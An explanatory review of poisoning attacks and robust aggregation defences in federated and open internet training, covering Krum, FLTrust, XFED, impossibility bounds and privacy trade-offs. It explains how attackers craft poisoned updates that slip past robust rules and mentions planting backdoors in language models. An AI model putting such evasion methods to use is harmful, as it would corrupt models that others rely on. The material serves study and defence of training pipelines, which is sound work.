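AUROR examines one parameter at a time. It sorts the users' gradients for that parameter into two clusters, and if the clusters are far enough apart, it treats the parameter as a sign of poisoning. It then removes any user who falls in the smaller cluster for more than half of these parameters. In one run it found 64 such parameters, all in the network's last layer. Two honest users each fell in the smaller cluster for three of the 64, far too few for AUROR to remove them.

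The filter caught every attacker when 10 to 30 per cent of users were malicious. At 30 per cent, the retrained model was only 3 percentage points less accurate than one trained without an attack, and the attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

Attackers could escape detection by poisoning less of their data. When 20 per cent of users were malicious and each poisoned only 14 per cent of their data, AUROR caught none of them, and the model read 34 per cent of 5s as 3s. Shen and colleagues count this as a success for the defence because the attack had become much weaker, but that error rate might still be too high for a bank using the model to read cheques. The attackers in these tests could change only their data, so the results don't cover falsified updates.

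### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The simplest robust rule takes the median of each parameter separately. If $x_k^i$ is contributor $i$'s value for parameter $k$, the result is $g_k = \text{median}\{x_k^1, \dots, x_k^n\}$. The trimmed mean instead discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter, a share $\beta$ at each end, and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

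The share $\beta$ has to be at least as large as the share of attackers, which the server can only guess.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these rules are when all the honest data come from the same source. With $n$ contributors, $N$ examples each and a share $\alpha$ of attackers, the trimmed mean has an error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

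leaving out constants. The second term is ordinary sampling error. It is 0.1 for 100 contributors, so if 10 per cent of them are malicious, they add about as much error as chance does. With a million contributors, nearly all the error comes from the attackers. The median has an extra term of $1/N$, which hardly matters when each contributor has plenty of data.

The formula also requires the honest gradients to be fairly free of extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions, the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Small errors in each parameter add up. For a network with 200,000 parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 450.

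Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that judges each update as a whole. They first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule works against one attacker but fails against two. One of them sends an extreme update, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average, which the rule then chooses.

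Their solution was Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. Krum counts only an update's near neighbours, so a distant accomplice has no effect. If up to $f$ of the $n$ contributors are malicious, the score of contributor $i$'s update, $V_i$, is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ contains its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. The server adopts the update with the lowest score. The proof requires $n$ to be greater than $2f + 2$.

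Suppose five contributors send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 9, and the server allows for one attacker. The rule then counts $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$ neighbours for each update.

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (1.3 is equally near) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
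| 9 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 59.29 + 62.41 = 121.70 |

Krum selects 1.0 and discards the other three honest updates along with the false one. A variant called MultiKrum discards fewer updates by averaging the $m$ with the lowest scores. With $m = 4$ it gives 1.075, the average of the four honest updates.

### Clipping and a trusted sample

Clipping keeps every update but limits its length to a threshold $\tau$:

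$$V_i \leftarrow V_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert V_i \rVert}\right)$$

It is the easiest of these rules to combine with secure aggregation, because it needs only a proof of each update's size. The others, in their usual form, require the server to see each update.

FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues published in 2020, gives the server a small dataset of its own that it knows to be clean. In each round the server computes an update $V_0$ from this data and gives every contributor a trust score,

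$$T_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{V_i \cdot V_0}{\lVert V_i \rVert\, \lVert V_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, so it is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they are more than 90° apart. The server rescales all the updates to the length of $V_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

The rules give these results for the same five updates:

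| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.66 |
| Median | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.13 |
| Krum | 1.0 |
| MultiKrum, averaging the best four | 1.075 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 1.16 |
| FLTrust, if the server's own update is 1.0 | 1.0 |

All six robust rules come close to the honest average, but the attacker in this example made no attempt to hide.

### Attacks that hide among honest updates

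In 2019 Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed that attackers can do serious damage without sending extreme values. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates, using the updates their own devices would have sent without the attack. They then all send $\mu - z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that some honest updates are further from the mean.

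This defeats Krum because the false updates get the best scores. Suppose $z = 0.5$ and the honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters. The average squared distance between two honest updates is then $2d\sigma^2$, but between a false update and an honest one it is only $(1 + z^2)d\sigma^2 = 1.25d\sigma^2$. The attackers' updates are also identical, so the distance between them is zero.

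A shift of half a standard deviation matters because the spread among honest updates is often larger than their mean. If the honest mean for some parameter is $0.2\sigma$, subtracting $0.5\sigma$ gives a false value of $-0.3\sigma$, and training moves that parameter the wrong way.

Krum's guarantee doesn't cover this situation. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires the true gradient to be longer than the typical distance between it and an honest update, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of contributors and the number of attackers. With 100 contributors and 10 attackers, that factor is about 21. Contributors can shorten the distance by using larger batches, but the gradient shrinks as training nears its end.

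Attacks can be even more effective when the attackers know which rule the server uses. In 2020, Minghong Fang and colleagues designed attacks against specific rules. The attackers work out which way each parameter would move without them, then push it the other way as far as the rule allows. Against a median or trimmed mean, they send values slightly more extreme than any honest participant's. Against Krum, they search for the largest harmful update that Krum will still select, and place their other updates close to it to improve that update's score.

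These attacks assume that the attackers share information. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, argue that this is unrealistic for phones, because a network of 200,000 infected devices taking orders from one server would be costly to run and easy to spot. Their own attack needs no communication after the initial infection. Each device trains honestly to get a new model $w^b$ and then sends

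$$w^m = w^b - \mu \frac{w^b}{\lVert w^b \rVert}$$

which pulls all the parameters towards zero. Since every device starts the round from the same shared model, the pulls point in nearly the same direction without anyone having to arrange it.

The device can set the strength $\mu$ without knowing the server's rule, using how much the shared model changed in each past round. Late in training, these changes are about as large as the differences between honest contributors' updates. For each parameter, the device takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. It uses the magnitude of the resulting vector as $\mu$.

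Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with older attacks on six datasets. The results below are for CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 contributors, 20 per cent of whom were malicious. FLAME is a newer defence that groups similar updates into clusters.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to small shifts (Baruch) | Points lost to fitted attack (Fang) | Points lost to XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
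| Plain average | 86.5% | 38.9 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4% | 18.8 | 34.6 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 38.6 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| MultiKrum | 81.6% | 22.4 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 62.2 | not tested | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.7 | not tested | 8.8 |

With a plain average, XFED reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes. The robust rules did better, but only FLTrust kept the loss of accuracy below ten points against every attack tested against it. When there was no attack, every robust rule produced a model 2 to 6 points less accurate than the plain average did, even though the contributors' data were alike.

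In this table, an older attack did at least slightly more damage than XFED to the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum, although Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beat all the other attacks by a wide margin in almost every case. XFED succeeded most clearly against newer defences. On MNIST, four of these lost 79 to 81 points, while the three older rules lost 12 to 15. The newer defences may rely on signs of attack that XFED doesn't show.

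The share of attackers is also 2,000 times the 0.01 per cent that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for falsified updates from phones. Mouri and colleagues answer that ordinary malware has spread silently before. An attack that needs no coordination is easier to run once the phones are infected, but infecting them is the harder part. For a phone network, these results show what could happen under extreme conditions rather than what is likely. They are more relevant where attackers can register fake accounts cheaply, or where ten organisations train together and two have been hacked.

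### What the theory guarantees

Engineers have generally preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it works better in experiments, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure a rule $F$ by a single number, its robustness coefficient:

$$\kappa^\star = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

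Here $S$ is the set of $n - f$ honest contributors and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of their updates. The top of the fraction is the rule's squared error and the bottom is the variance of the honest updates. "Sup" means the worst case over all possible updates and every possible set $S$. The older definition allowed any $\kappa$ large enough to bound this ratio, so a rule had no single value of $\kappa$, and analyses that researchers had thought tight turned out to be loose.

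With 100 contributors, 10 of them attackers, Krum's coefficient lies between 1.20 and 6.56 by the formulas. MultiKrum's coefficient, when it averages the best 90 updates, lies between 0.50 and 2.62. MultiKrum's lower range suggests it is better, but the two ranges overlap, so the proof doesn't establish this.

The coefficient is a ratio of squares, so a value of 2.62 means that the result can be at most $\sqrt{2.62} \approx 1.6$ times the honest spread away from the honest average. In the example with five updates, the four honest ones have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.148. The bound for five contributors and one attacker is 4.43, which keeps MultiKrum's result within 0.31 of 1.075 whatever the fifth contributor sends. (The theorem uses a version of the score that counts one more neighbour than the original.)

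This limit offers real protection, because a plain average has none. If a rule has a finite coefficient, standard training also settles close to a point that minimises the honest contributors' loss, with an extra error proportional to the coefficient.

But the limit depends on how much the honest contributors disagree. With 100 contributors, once the spread of honest updates exceeds about 0.6 times the length of the average update, the guarantee no longer rules out a step in the wrong direction. Baruch and colleagues' attack exploits this weakness. The guarantee also limits how far the result can move but not in which direction, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor that needs only small changes.

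### Does robustness prevent learning?

In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue that no rule can solve this problem. They divide nearly all existing rules into two classes. Distance-based rules, such as Krum and clipping, measure how far an update is from a reference point. Behaviour-based rules test an update on data to see whether it makes the model worse.

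For filtering by distance, they suppose that a participant could choose a reference point and a threshold such that every update inside the threshold was harmless and every update outside it was malicious. That participant could generate random updates, keep the ones that passed and build a good model alone. A participant with a perfect filter would therefore have nothing to learn from the others.

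If the filter is imperfect, attackers can send harmful updates that stay just inside the threshold $\delta$ in every round. They need about $D/\delta$ rounds to move the model a distance $D$. The server can slow them by lowering $\delta$, but this also slows honest contributors.

A similar argument applies to judging updates by their behaviour, because a participant can test an update only on the data it has. If that data represents the whole task well, the participant could have trained a good model alone. Otherwise, it will misjudge updates that concern the missing parts.

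The experiments support the general pattern. In one, 2 of 20 users tried to turn an MNIST model into one whose parameters were all zero. Each honest user defended itself by clipping the others' updates relative to its own. With $\delta = 0.5$, the attackers made little progress, but the honest users learned almost nothing in 50 rounds even without an attack. With $\delta = 5$, the honest users learned quickly without an attack, but under attack they lost almost all control of the model by round 50. Letting each user calculate $\delta$ from how much the updates it received varied made things worse, because the attackers could nearly triple $\delta$ by sending updates that increased the variation.

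The attack's effect depended heavily on how the data were spread across users. When the users' data were alike, the model kept learning during the attack but also drifted towards the attackers' target. When the data differed, the honest users learned nothing under any of the three rules tested, and with MultiKrum the attackers eventually took over the model.

To test rules that judge updates by their effect on the model's behaviour, Raynal and Troncoso gave one participant a tenth of the MNIST training data and had it judge honest users' updates, some of which happened to make the model worse. Using two published rules, the participant accepted 32 and 37 per cent of the harmful updates. A deliberate attacker would presumably get a larger share accepted.

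Raynal and Troncoso's two realistic examples are less convincing. In a diabetes test with 2 malicious users out of 10, the final model told every patient that they didn't have diabetes, yet its error rate of 32 per cent matched the best result in the study they were reproducing. This is a good warning against judging a medical model by its error rate. In a driving test, the model's steering error was more than twice the published figure, but they trained for 300 rounds instead of the original 3,000, so the attack may not have caused all the difference.

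They conclude that "robustness can only be achieved at the cost of removing learning gains", but the proof supports a narrower claim. It covers perfect filters and assumes that the participant already has the knowledge the filter needs. A median doesn't need that knowledge, because it takes its reference point from the other contributors. A server with no data of its own can take the median of nine 1s and one 1,000 and get the right answer, 1, despite the attacker.

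That works because the nine honest contributors agree. When they disagree, the attacker can shift the result in proportion to the disagreement, as Bareilles and colleagues' coefficient also implies. The conflict therefore grows with disagreement, and it is worst where contributors have the most to learn from one another. Suppose one of ten hospitals treats a rare cancer, and on a parameter that matters only for that cancer, it sends 5 while the other nine send 0. The median is 0, which discards what the tenth hospital joined to contribute, and a version of MultiKrum that drops one update will probably drop that hospital's.

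Some recent defences try to keep unusual honest updates. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two contributors to be honest. It reduces every update to the two dimensions in which the updates vary most, and uses the distance between two known honest updates to decide how close others must be to count as neighbours. It then adds artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster so that unusual honest updates just outside can join it. The method assumes that false updates differ from honest ones more than honest ones differ from each other, but Baruch and colleagues designed their attack to avoid this difference. An attacker might also hide malicious changes in the dimensions that the server discards. Zhang and colleagues bound how far a false update that passes the filter can be from an honest one, but the bound grows with the number of parameters.

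Trusted data offer another way to keep unusual updates instead of rejecting them. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compute a reference direction from a small vetted dataset and turn each update towards it. They prove that training converges even when honest participants' data differ, and they relax the usual limit on the share of participants who can be attackers.

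Mouri and colleagues object that a trusted dataset breaks the basic rule of federated learning, that the server holds no contributor's data. A developer could collect a sample separately instead, for example from paid volunteers, but it would still have to resemble data the developer has never seen. This was easy in the CIFAR-10 test, where FLTrust did well, because everyone's pictures came from the same mix. In the hospital example, if the trusted sample contains no cases of the rare cancer, the server will pull the tenth hospital's update towards a model that can't recognise that cancer.

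## Are there limits that no defence can overcome?

Better averaging rules reduce an attacker's influence, but no rule removes it entirely. Sometimes two different groups of honest people could have produced exactly the same data, and no calculation can then determine which group did.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the best-known limit of this kind. If an attacker controls a share of the training examples of at least

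$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

then no learner can guarantee an error rate below $e$. For an error of 5 per cent, that share is about 4.8 per cent.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a shorter proof, which a spam filter can illustrate. Suppose 95 per cent of messages are newsletters that everybody wants. The other 5 per cent are invoices from one firm, which are either all genuine or all fraudulent. The attacker contributes only mislabelled invoices. Out of a million training messages, 47,619 come from the attacker and 952,381 are honest. Five per cent of the honest ones, also 47,619, are correctly labelled invoices. The training data therefore contains equal numbers of invoices marked "genuine" and "fraudulent", whichever is true. If the filter guesses wrong, it misclassifies 5 per cent of all mail. Collecting more messages doesn't help, because the two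 numbers stay equal.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state and can change both the message and its label. The learner has no trusted examples and must succeed no matter how common or rare each kind of message is. Random mistakes are far less harmful. If labels are reversed only at random, a learner with enough data can tolerate any error rate below one half, because the correct label is still the more common one for every kind of message.

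A learner can also halve the limit by giving random answers. If the spam filter tosses a coin for each invoice, it gets half of them wrong in either case, or 2.5 per cent of all mail. Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for random predictions, but this limit doesn't. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that a learner can in general get arbitrarily close to the halved limit with a reasonable amount of data. An error of 5 per cent is then possible with up to about 9.1 per cent malicious examples. Random answers lower the average error, but the owner of the mailbox still can't rely on the answer for any particular invoice.

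### Ten contributors and three possible liars

The same ambiguity arises when contributors send numbers. Suppose seven of ten contributors send 0 and three send 1, and up to three of the ten may be lying. If the three who sent 1 are lying, the average of the honest numbers is 0. If three of those who sent 0 are lying, it is 3/7 (about 0.43). The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The safest answer is the midpoint, which is off by about 0.21 in both cases, because any other answer would be further off in one of them.

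The median of these numbers is 0, which is exactly right in one case and wrong by 0.43 in the other. Bareilles and colleagues note that every robust rule has a robustness coefficient of at least

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

or 3/4 for ten contributors and three attackers. The example reaches exactly that value. When the median is wrong, its squared error is 0.184, three quarters of the honest contributors' variance of 0.245. The liars can hide only because some honest contributors might really have sent a different number.

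### The limit in federated learning

Federated training poses this problem again in every round, with gradients in place of single numbers. The bound by Farhadkhani and colleagues assumes a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that this fails even for simple regression, where the differences can grow without limit as the model moves away from a good fit. They allow for that growth by assuming

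$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert^2$$

where $L_i$ is contributor $i$'s loss and $L$ is the honest average. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains when the model fits the honest data as well as it can, and $B$ measures how quickly disagreement grows as the fit gets worse. With $f$ attackers among $n$ contributors, a share of $\alpha = f/n$, no method can guarantee a loss closer to the best possible than

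$$\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-(2+B^2)\,\alpha}$$

where $\mu$ is the steepness of the loss, as before. The proof constructs two groups of contributors, either of which could be the honest one, as in the example with ten numbers. The table gives the second factor for 100 contributors.

| Attackers | $B^2 = 0$ | $B^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
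| 25 | 0.500 | no guarantee possible |

Once the share of attackers reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, the error can be arbitrarily large. Theorists had put this breaking point at one half, but in experiments defences kept failing at smaller shares. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest contributors who each held examples of only one digit. Four robust aggregation rules, including the median and Krum, failed once more than a quarter of the contributors were attackers.

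Some methods already come within a constant factor of the smallest possible error. One averages each update with its nearest neighbours, then applies a rule such as the trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that also tolerates the largest possible share of attackers. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved matching limits for training on small random batches. Small batches make honest gradients noisier, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. If each contributor sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, the error from this noise disappears over time, but the error from real disagreement between honest contributors remains. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes another rule whose error has the best possible order, so new averaging rules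 can probably reduce the error only by a constant factor.

### The case that large models can't be made safe

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, apply limits like these to language models and recommendation systems. They argue that a large model can't be both highly accurate and secure, for three reasons:

- Its developers need text from users nobody has vetted. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day would produce a million billion words in a decade.
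- It has an enormous number of parameters, because the most accurate models memorise much of their training data.
- Its users differ. People finish the sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, and more data from each of them won't make them agree.

The next step connects training to averaging. Each training step averages the users' gradients, so a secure method has to estimate that average despite attackers, a task that statisticians call robust mean estimation. In the simplest case, training and averaging are the same problem. If user $n$ has a vector $x_n$ and the loss $\lVert \theta - x_n\rVert^2$, the best model $\theta$ is the average of the users' vectors. A method that could secure every learning problem would therefore also secure averaging, and averaging has a proven limit. If all the vectors have length at most $\Delta$ and $f$ of the $N$ users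 are malicious, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than

$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect $\Delta$ to grow like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, $\Delta$ would be about a million. If one user in a thousand is malicious, the error would then be at least 1,000, and its square at least a million.

A total squared error of a million over a trillion parameters means that each parameter is off by about 0.001 on average, when honest values are around 1. The error is a thousandth of $\Delta$ for a model of any size, so this theorem doesn't show that larger models are relatively easier to corrupt. A small error in every parameter could still matter if the attacker chooses its direction well, but the theorem doesn't cover how the error affects the model's behaviour.

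The connection to averaging is also limited, because it only rules out a method that works for every learning problem. A particular language model may be easier to protect than the worst case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure when most users are honest and each has plenty of data from the same source, so their case depends on how much users differ. It is strong for contested opinions and much weaker for grammar or arithmetic, where most people's text agrees. The claim about memorisation only partly fits today's language models, since a model trained on 20 or more tokens per parameter can't store all its text word for word. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that large models are "bound to be dangerous", which goes well beyond what the theorems establish.

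### The poison of dimensionality

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, makes a more direct case that size itself helps attackers. He studied linear and logistic regression with $D$ parameters, $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisoned ones. In place of the plain average, the server uses one of two robust rules on the gradients of individual examples. It can clip them, or take their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Hoang proved that if

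$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

the attackers can choose any model they like and almost always make it a point where training stops. If there are 100 honest examples for each poisoned one, this happens from about 1.7 million parameters.

This is because a single example gives little information about the right direction in a high-dimensional space. Honest gradients are almost at right angles to one another, so they largely cancel out. At the attackers' chosen model, the combined pull of $H$ honest examples, with each gradient limited to a length of 1, is at most about $13H/\sqrt{D}$. The attackers supply examples that this model fits perfectly, so their gradients there are zero. The geometric median stays at zero as long as the honest pull is no greater than $P$, the number of poisoned examples. With 1.7 million parameters, $\sqrt{D}$ is about 1,300, so one poisoned example is enough to offset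 about 100 honest ones. The poisoned inputs can look exactly like honest ones, since only their labels need to come from the attackers' model.

Hoang's main theorem implies that training stops at the attackers' model if it gets there, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The theorem also requires very large datasets, with about 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters. A variant covers smaller datasets if the attackers supply at least $728\sqrt{H \ln D}$ examples. These constants probably come from the method of proof, and weaker conditions may be enough in practice. In Hoang's experiments on artificial data and on pictures of digits and clothes, giving the model fewer features made it less expressive but also gave poisoners less to exploit.

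The theorem also assumes that honest inputs vary equally in every direction, whereas real pictures and sentences vary much more in some directions than in others. It also has the server compare gradients from single examples. If each contributor instead sent an average over thousands of examples, the honest gradients would agree far better and attackers would have less room to distort the result.

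### When the number of parameters matters

Some methods of robust mean estimation largely avoid the problem of dimension. In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and separately Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, published efficient methods whose error hardly grows with the number of dimensions. The methods rely on a side effect of the attack. To shift the average by $s$ in some direction, a share $\alpha$ of attackers has to sit at a distance of about $s/\alpha$ in that direction, which adds about $s^2/\alpha$ to the variance there. Suppose the server knows that honest updates have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. It can find the direction with the most variance, discard the most extreme updates along it, and repeat until nothing exceeds what honest updates would produce. The attackers who remain can shift the average by only about

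$$s \approx \sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$$

With 1 per cent attackers, that is a tenth of $\sigma$, whether there are ten parameters or ten billion.

This guarantee needs at least roughly as many updates as parameters, because otherwise the server can't estimate how much honest updates vary in each direction. Even a small model with 200,000 parameters has 40 times as many parameters as a round with 5,000 phones has updates. The limit on variance may also be large if honest contributors split into camps, as the ten in the example did.

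*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) divides the disagreement between honest contributors in regression into two main parts. The first is real differences between the contributors' correct models, which don't shrink with more data. The second is sampling noise, which grows with the number of parameters (the dimension) but shrinks in proportion to the number of examples each contributor uses per round. Contributors with enough data can therefore remove the effect of dimension. The analysis assumes that all contributors' inputs vary in the same way, so it doesn't cover cases such as the digit experiment, where each contributor saw only one digit.

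A phone owner has typed far fewer words than a large model has parameters, so sampling noise would be severe for large models trained on phones. The problem is much smaller for hospitals that each train a small model on thousands of scans. The theory is a poor guide to language models trained on web text, since developers don't average one gradient per author. Experiments on such models give mixed evidence on whether larger ones are more vulnerable. The larger agents that Hu and colleagues tested were easier to backdoor, but tuning removed more of the planted opinions from the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested.

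### Do the limits matter in practice?

All these limits describe the worst case, and ordinary data may be easier to defend. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports efficient algorithms for learning rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. These algorithms tolerate more malicious data when the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a uniform one. Allouah and colleagues found that guarantees based on the older assumption about disagreement were far too pessimistic to be useful. Their own guarantee matched the measured errors much more closely, but when more than a quarter of contributors were malicious, it allowed a larger error than the model had before training.

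When attackers are very rare, the limits on average error hardly matter. If 0.01 per cent of examples are malicious, Kearns and Li's theorem rules out only error rates below about 0.01 per cent. But if one of ten hospitals is an attacker, the second factor in Allouah and colleagues' bound is at least 1/8, so real disagreement among the honest hospitals could cause substantial error.

Rare inputs are much less safe. In the spam example, the attacker targeted only the invoices, not the newsletters. If one message in a million were an invoice, about one malicious message in a million would be enough to make the filter no better than chance on invoices. A backdoor is the extreme case, because honest data may not contain its trigger at all. This fits the finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor, however much clean text the model was trained on.

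### What trusted data changes

The impossibility proofs assume that the learner can't tell honest contributors from attackers, but trusted information weakens that assumption. In the example with ten contributors, suppose the server knows that one of the three who sent 1 is honest. The honest average must then lie between 1/8 and 3/7, and the unavoidable error falls from 0.21 to 0.15. Ruan and colleagues' framework therefore excludes methods that use clean data on the server, so its limits don't apply to rules such as FLTrust.

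Even unlabelled data can help if the developer trusts it. Blanc studied an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and choose which examples to corrupt. If the attacker corrupts a share $\eta$ of the examples, the best possible error is $2\eta$ for deterministic predictions and $1.5\eta$ for randomised ones. It falls to $\eta$ if the learner also has enough trusted unlabelled examples, because these show how common each kind of input really is. Blanc's method needs more of these than labelled examples, but they may be cheaper to collect.

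A learner could also return several models when the data don't show which is right. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) uses this approach to get round a related impossibility, involving errors in the inputs, with a short list that includes at least one accurate model. Training the spam filter this way could produce two versions, one that accepts the invoices and one that blocks them, and a single trusted invoice would be enough to choose between them. But if only one message in a million is an invoice, the developer would have to check about a million random messages to find one, so a small random sample of trusted data mostly protects common inputs. An expert who knows which rare cases matter can look for them directly.

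El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want developers to verify who supplies their data, for example by giving each person a single digital identity that can't be duplicated. This would make Sybil attacks harder and reduce the share of attackers in every formula above, but it wouldn't stop real people from lying or make honest people agree.

### How privacy makes the conflict worse

Differential privacy can make robust aggregation harder. The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In the version that protects a contributor's whole dataset, replacing that dataset may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $\exp(\varepsilon)$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The server meets this limit by adding noise, and it must add more if one contributor can change the result a lot. A plain average of clipped updates changes little when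 one contributor's data change, but a robust rule may switch from one group of updates to another, so it can need much more noise.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a limit for training that has to be both private and robust. Leaving out constant factors, the average squared gradient at the end of training can't be guaranteed to fall below

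$$\frac{f}{n}G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}$$

The left-hand term is due to the attackers, and the rest is due to privacy. The privacy part grows with the number of model parameters. Attackers increase it by up to half, and they also leave fewer honest contributors to hide among. Both parts are proportional to $G^2$, so they vanish if honest contributors agree.

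The privacy term shrinks sharply as the number of contributors grows. For a model with 200,000 parameters, $\varepsilon$ just below 1 and $\delta$ of one in ten million, a thousand honest contributors and hardly any attackers give a privacy term of about $3.2\,G^2$, which is larger than the disagreement among the honest contributors. With a million contributors, it is about $0.000003\,G^2$. This suits Google's approach of training small models on very many phones. With only a few hospitals, the same level of privacy would make the term much larger.

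Xiang and colleagues also designed a method that reaches this limit, up to constant factors, for losses with a single well-shaped valley. Before applying a robust rule, the server blends each contributor's message with the previous round's noisy result. This reduces how much one contributor can change the result, so the server needs to add less noise. But the server has to see every message, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent, and the contributors have to trust the server.

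El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more pessimistic about privacy. They use an older bound in which the squared error grows with $d\Delta^2/N^2$. If $\Delta$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$, this becomes roughly $d^2/N^2$, so an accurate private model would need far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters. Clipping every update to a fixed length keeps $\Delta$ from growing, so far fewer users are needed, but it distorts the honest updates that it shortens.

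Developers can also reduce the noise by choosing a larger $\varepsilon$, but this soon weakens the privacy guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a value of 14 in Apple's iOS 10, which would allow one person's data to make some outcome about 1.2 million times more likely.

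## How do training runs open to anyone on the internet handle untrusted participants?

Training runs that anyone can join pool computing power and take their text from public datasets, so they relieve a shortage of machines but don't add to the supply of data. Checking strangers' updates by repeating all their work would take as many machines again, so organisers need checks that use less computing power.

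One option is to admit only approved participants. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. Only approved participants could contribute, with at most 14 machines at a time (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). As with hospitals, security then depends largely on how far the organiser can trust the participants. Two runs in 2026 did not require approval.

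### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI reported the first of these runs in March 2026. Its model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, mostly web text. Anyone could join without approval, but each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pays contributors in its own currency.

In each round, a contributor ran 30 training steps on its own copy of the model, which took 20 minutes. It then kept only the largest changes, rounded them heavily and uploaded the result. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller, so exchanging them took about 70 seconds.

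On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted, with a limit of 20. Over the whole run, Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 contributors by their blockchain account numbers. They treat 70 as a minimum because an account number can change hands, but the number of people could be lower because one person may have held several account numbers.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

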